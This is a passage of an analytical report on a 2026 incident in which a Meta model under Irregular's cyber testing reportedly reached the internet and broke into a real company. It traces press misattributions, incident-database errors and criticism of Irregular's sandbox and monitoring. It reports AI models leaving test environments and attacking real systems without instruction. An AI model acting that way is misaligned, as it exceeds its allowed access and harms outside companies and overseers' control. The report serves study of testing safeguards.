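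Meta might have struggled to answer some of the other questions, because Irregular had run the test and Meta may not have had the transcripts. Her staff also seem to have written a few questions with OpenAI in mind. She asked who at Meta could approve running a model with "reduced cyber-related refusals", which is nearly the phrase OpenAI used for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

No reply from Meta has turned up. The company may have answered privately, or it may have declined to answer, since a single senator cannot compel a reply.

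### How a leaked name became Meta's own disclosure

Blunt Rochester wrote in her letter that Meta had "disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model gained unauthorized internet access". Meta had said only that it was "one of our models". The model's name had been leaked, but the letter attributed it to Meta.

Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, had attributed the model's name to one unnamed person. Wire copy in the Australian newspaper Shepparton News preserved that attribution by quoting Meta's statement and then reporting separately that The Information, "citing sources", had named the model.

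Two other outlets were less careful about attributing the model's name. The security site CyberInsider credited it to "Reuters, citing sources familiar with the matter". The source was actually The Information's, so this made it look as if a second newsroom had confirmed the name, although CyberInsider did tell readers that Meta had not. SiliconANGLE also said that Meta had not confirmed the name, but in the next paragraph it described the test as an evaluation of "Muse Spark 1.1's hacking capabilities", without crediting anyone.

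The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company* put the sentence "The model was Muse Spark 1.1" between two passages from Meta's statement, where it reads like part of Meta's account. CNN went further in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), making "Meta's Muse Spark model" the subject of a sentence and completing it with Meta's own words. Cyber Daily made its misattribution in the same way.

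The letter went furthest, since "disclosed" implies that Meta had volunteered the model's name. Its footnote for that sentence cites the Reuters story by Rajveer Pardesi and Mrinmay Dey, but the fuller version of that story credited the name to The Information, so Blunt Rochester's staff did not get the mistake from the source they cited. They did try to separate Meta's account from the press's. They attributed the detail that the test was a capture-the-flag exercise to "subsequent reporting", with a footnote to the Guardian, but wrongly credited the model's name to Meta.

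Reports seem to have attributed other details to the wrong company too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 10 August that, according to Meta, its model had been told to hack a fictitious company and had broken into a real one with the same name. The quoted parts of Meta's statement contain nothing about names. OpenAI had described such a mix-up on 4 August, and Semafor had reported on 7 August that one of Irregular's scenarios contained it. Meta may have told one reporter more than it told the others, but more likely someone filled a gap in Meta's account with a detail from OpenAI's. In September Constantin said OpenAI had blamed "a misunderstanding with Irregular", but that explanation was Anthropic's.

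Even if the Inquirer's attribution is wrong, the detail is probably true of Meta's case, given what Irregular published four days later. The model's name is probably right too, since Meta's July report shows that Irregular had tested Muse Spark 1.1.

Other versions may have been involved, though. Irregular usually runs at least one older model for comparison, so the original Muse Spark could have been in the same batch of tests. Muse Spark 1.2 came out on 5 August and could have been in testing before Irregular fixed the fault in late July. The version affects the answer to Blunt Rochester's question about how the model differed from those available to the public. Muse Spark 1.1 had been on the market for four weeks when the story broke, but if the model was an early build of 1.2, the public could not yet have used it.

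The letter could also mislead later researchers who want to confirm the name. They might reasonably trust a US senator's letter that says Meta disclosed it, but the name in the letter comes from the same unnamed person who spoke to Mann.

### What the incident databases recorded

The entry in the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm involving AI, was worded more carefully. *Incident 1649* (2026), edited by Daniel Atherton, describes the model as "reportedly identified as Muse Spark 1.1" and is equally cautious about what happened inside the affected company. That wording was still in place on 29 November. Atherton also used the Reuters story, along with articles from BleepingComputer and the Washington Post, so it was possible to read the same source carefully and get this right.

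The entry gives the incident date as 5 August, but that is when the breach became public, not when it happened. A researcher using the database to order the summer's incidents would place Meta's after the attack on Hugging Face, though it may well have come first.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to write summaries of events and classify them. The OECD labels this text "AI generated" and warns readers not to report it as its official view. The software classifies an event as an "incident" if it finds that harm has occurred, and as a "hazard" if harm was only possible.

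The monitor published at least six entries that mention Meta's breach, and two of them, both dated 6 August, differ on whether it did any damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) found "harm to property and disruption of operations". The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) said no damage had occurred and called the breach an "attempted cyberattack". It still classed the event as an incident, reasoning that an attack is a harm in itself, and listed only reputational harm.

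Both entries went beyond the evidence. The only public sign of damage is the claim by The Information's source that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Such a change might disrupt a business or might go unnoticed, so "disruption of operations" was a guess. "No damage" was a worse guess, because it contradicted the source and Meta had not said whether there was damage. "Attempted" was wrong, because Meta had confirmed that the model exploited a vulnerability. The same entry also described the AI model as misconfigured, but the fault was in the sandbox.

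Some of the other entries mixed up separate events. The OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combined the breach with an unrelated New Mexico court order that Meta pay $567 million over harm to children's mental health. As a result, its record of a hacking test lists children among those affected and psychological harm among the consequences.

The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) credited the UK's AISI, under its former name, with revealing the incidents at all three labs, although AISI had reported only its own. By 23 August, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) described Meta's and Anthropic's models as escaping from controlled environments and attacking platforms, "notably Hugging Face", although only OpenAI's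 models had done that. It also mentions an official investigation by Alabama. Because the entry focuses on Hugging Face, the investigation probably concerned OpenAI, and it is not evidence that Alabama was investigating Meta.

The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), dated 10 August, gave the most accurate account of the cause among the six entries. It traced the incidents at the three labs to Irregular's misconfigured test environment. But it covered the same breach as the other five, so anyone who measured AI incidents by counting the monitor's entries could count Meta's breach six times, with conflicting findings on harm.

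### Pressure on Irregular

Since Meta had blamed Irregular and would not elaborate, specialists directed many of their questions to the contractor. In its first reported response, Irregular took the drastic step of cutting off internet access for the models it tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt, the think-tank specialist who had called this a basic control, also told Semafor, "You'd think that of all the things that you've got to get right…".

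Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan may be right that the field needs new best practices, but that does little to excuse Irregular, which failed to follow an existing one. However, by Irregular's own argument, the cut-off makes some tests less realistic.

On 7 August The Record asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". By then Irregular had told Google about its break-ins. The refusal to answer was not a false statement, and confidentiality is a plausible reason for it.

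Irregular's post of 14 August is harder to defend. In the summary, Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until 18 September. Further down, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. A reader of the summary would have concluded that every affected lab had come forward, though Irregular knew that one had not.

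Critics could not have spotted this in August, but they found other problems. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told The Record that Irregular had given three different explanations for the clash between its invented company name and a real domain: human oversight, the domain's obscurity, and the possibility of someone registering a new domain after a test is designed. He argued that only one of these could be the actual cause.

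That is slightly too strict, because a careless check and an obscure domain can easily occur together. But the explanation affects whether the remedy would work. Irregular planned to recheck its invented names before each run, which would catch a newly registered domain, but would catch an old, obscure one only if the new check was better than the one that had missed it.

Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, criticised Irregular's defence of its monitoring, saying that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". The Record suggested that Irregular had contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient while promising more of it. The contradiction is mild, since Irregular had written that manual review was "still necessary". Woodward's complaint about the promised improvements is more serious. The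 post gave no dates for them, named no one responsible and set no criteria that outsiders could use to check them.

Interviews with Irregular's founders did not settle much. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, co-founder Omer Nevo said the company's focus was "shifting from understanding what happened" to helping the industry prepare for stronger models, though Irregular had only just said that its audit was unfinished. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, chief executive Dan Lahav said the models had done what they were asked to do in the tests. Irregular wrote in its post that they had attacked the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". The two accounts are compatible if Lahav meant only that the models had pursued the goal they were given, but they leave different impressions of who was at fault.

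Lahav spoke about the problem again on 3 November at a Bloomberg conference in London. According to EconoTimes, he said Irregular had corrected it the same day. He must have meant the day Irregular learned of it, because Anthropic's models had been getting online through Irregular's tests since at least April and nobody closed the connection until July.

Irregular does not seem to have lost its best-known customers over the criticism, at least at first. Globes reported on 11 August that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were continuing to work with the company while they investigated. The article mentioned no such assurance from Meta. A lab that dropped Irregular would have had few alternatives.

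In its August post, Irregular described in general terms what its promised white paper would cover: how testers and labs could agree more clearly on each test's setup, watch the models more closely and arrange in advance how to share evidence. The paper would also address when a model under test should have internet access at all. Irregular did not give a publication date, and no such paper had turned up by early December. It published a different paper in August, which Calcalist described as a position paper on why models that excel at sophisticated attacks still fail at simpler things.

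The AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed many of the same points within two months of its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the August incident. The institute had since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them, and it could now resume most of its testing. A public body with no customers to protect can publish more freely than a contractor, but AISI had also promised these changes in August and then reported on them.

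### Four months without a retrospective

Meta set no date for the retrospective in its email to Fortune (2026), so it has not technically missed a deadline. The incidents that other organisations reported that summer give some idea of how long a fuller account takes.

| Organisation | First account | Fuller account or follow-up | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | 21 July | 26 August | 36 |
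| Anthropic | 30 July | 9 September | 41 |
| AISI | 4 August | 1 October | 58 |
| Meta | 5 August | None found | 122 by 5 December |

OpenAI and AISI had run the tests themselves, which made their work easier. Anthropic is the closest comparison to Meta because it also depended on Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had more incidents to explain but had the advantage of starting with its own transcripts. Meta has now taken about three times as long as Anthropic did.

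Meta's reason for waiting was good in August, but it weakened once Irregular had published the cause, and again when Anthropic showed that a lab could publish an account and later correct its errors. If Meta is waiting for Irregular's audit, it could wait a long time, because Irregular has not announced an end date. Meta may also be staying quiet out of legal caution, though no outlet has reported this. In August, The Record asked Meta and the other companies whether any victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch, and none of them answered.

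Meta may also have quietly published something, for example in the safety report for a later model. The AI Incident Database did not mention any such publication as of 29 November, but its editors do not always update old entries.
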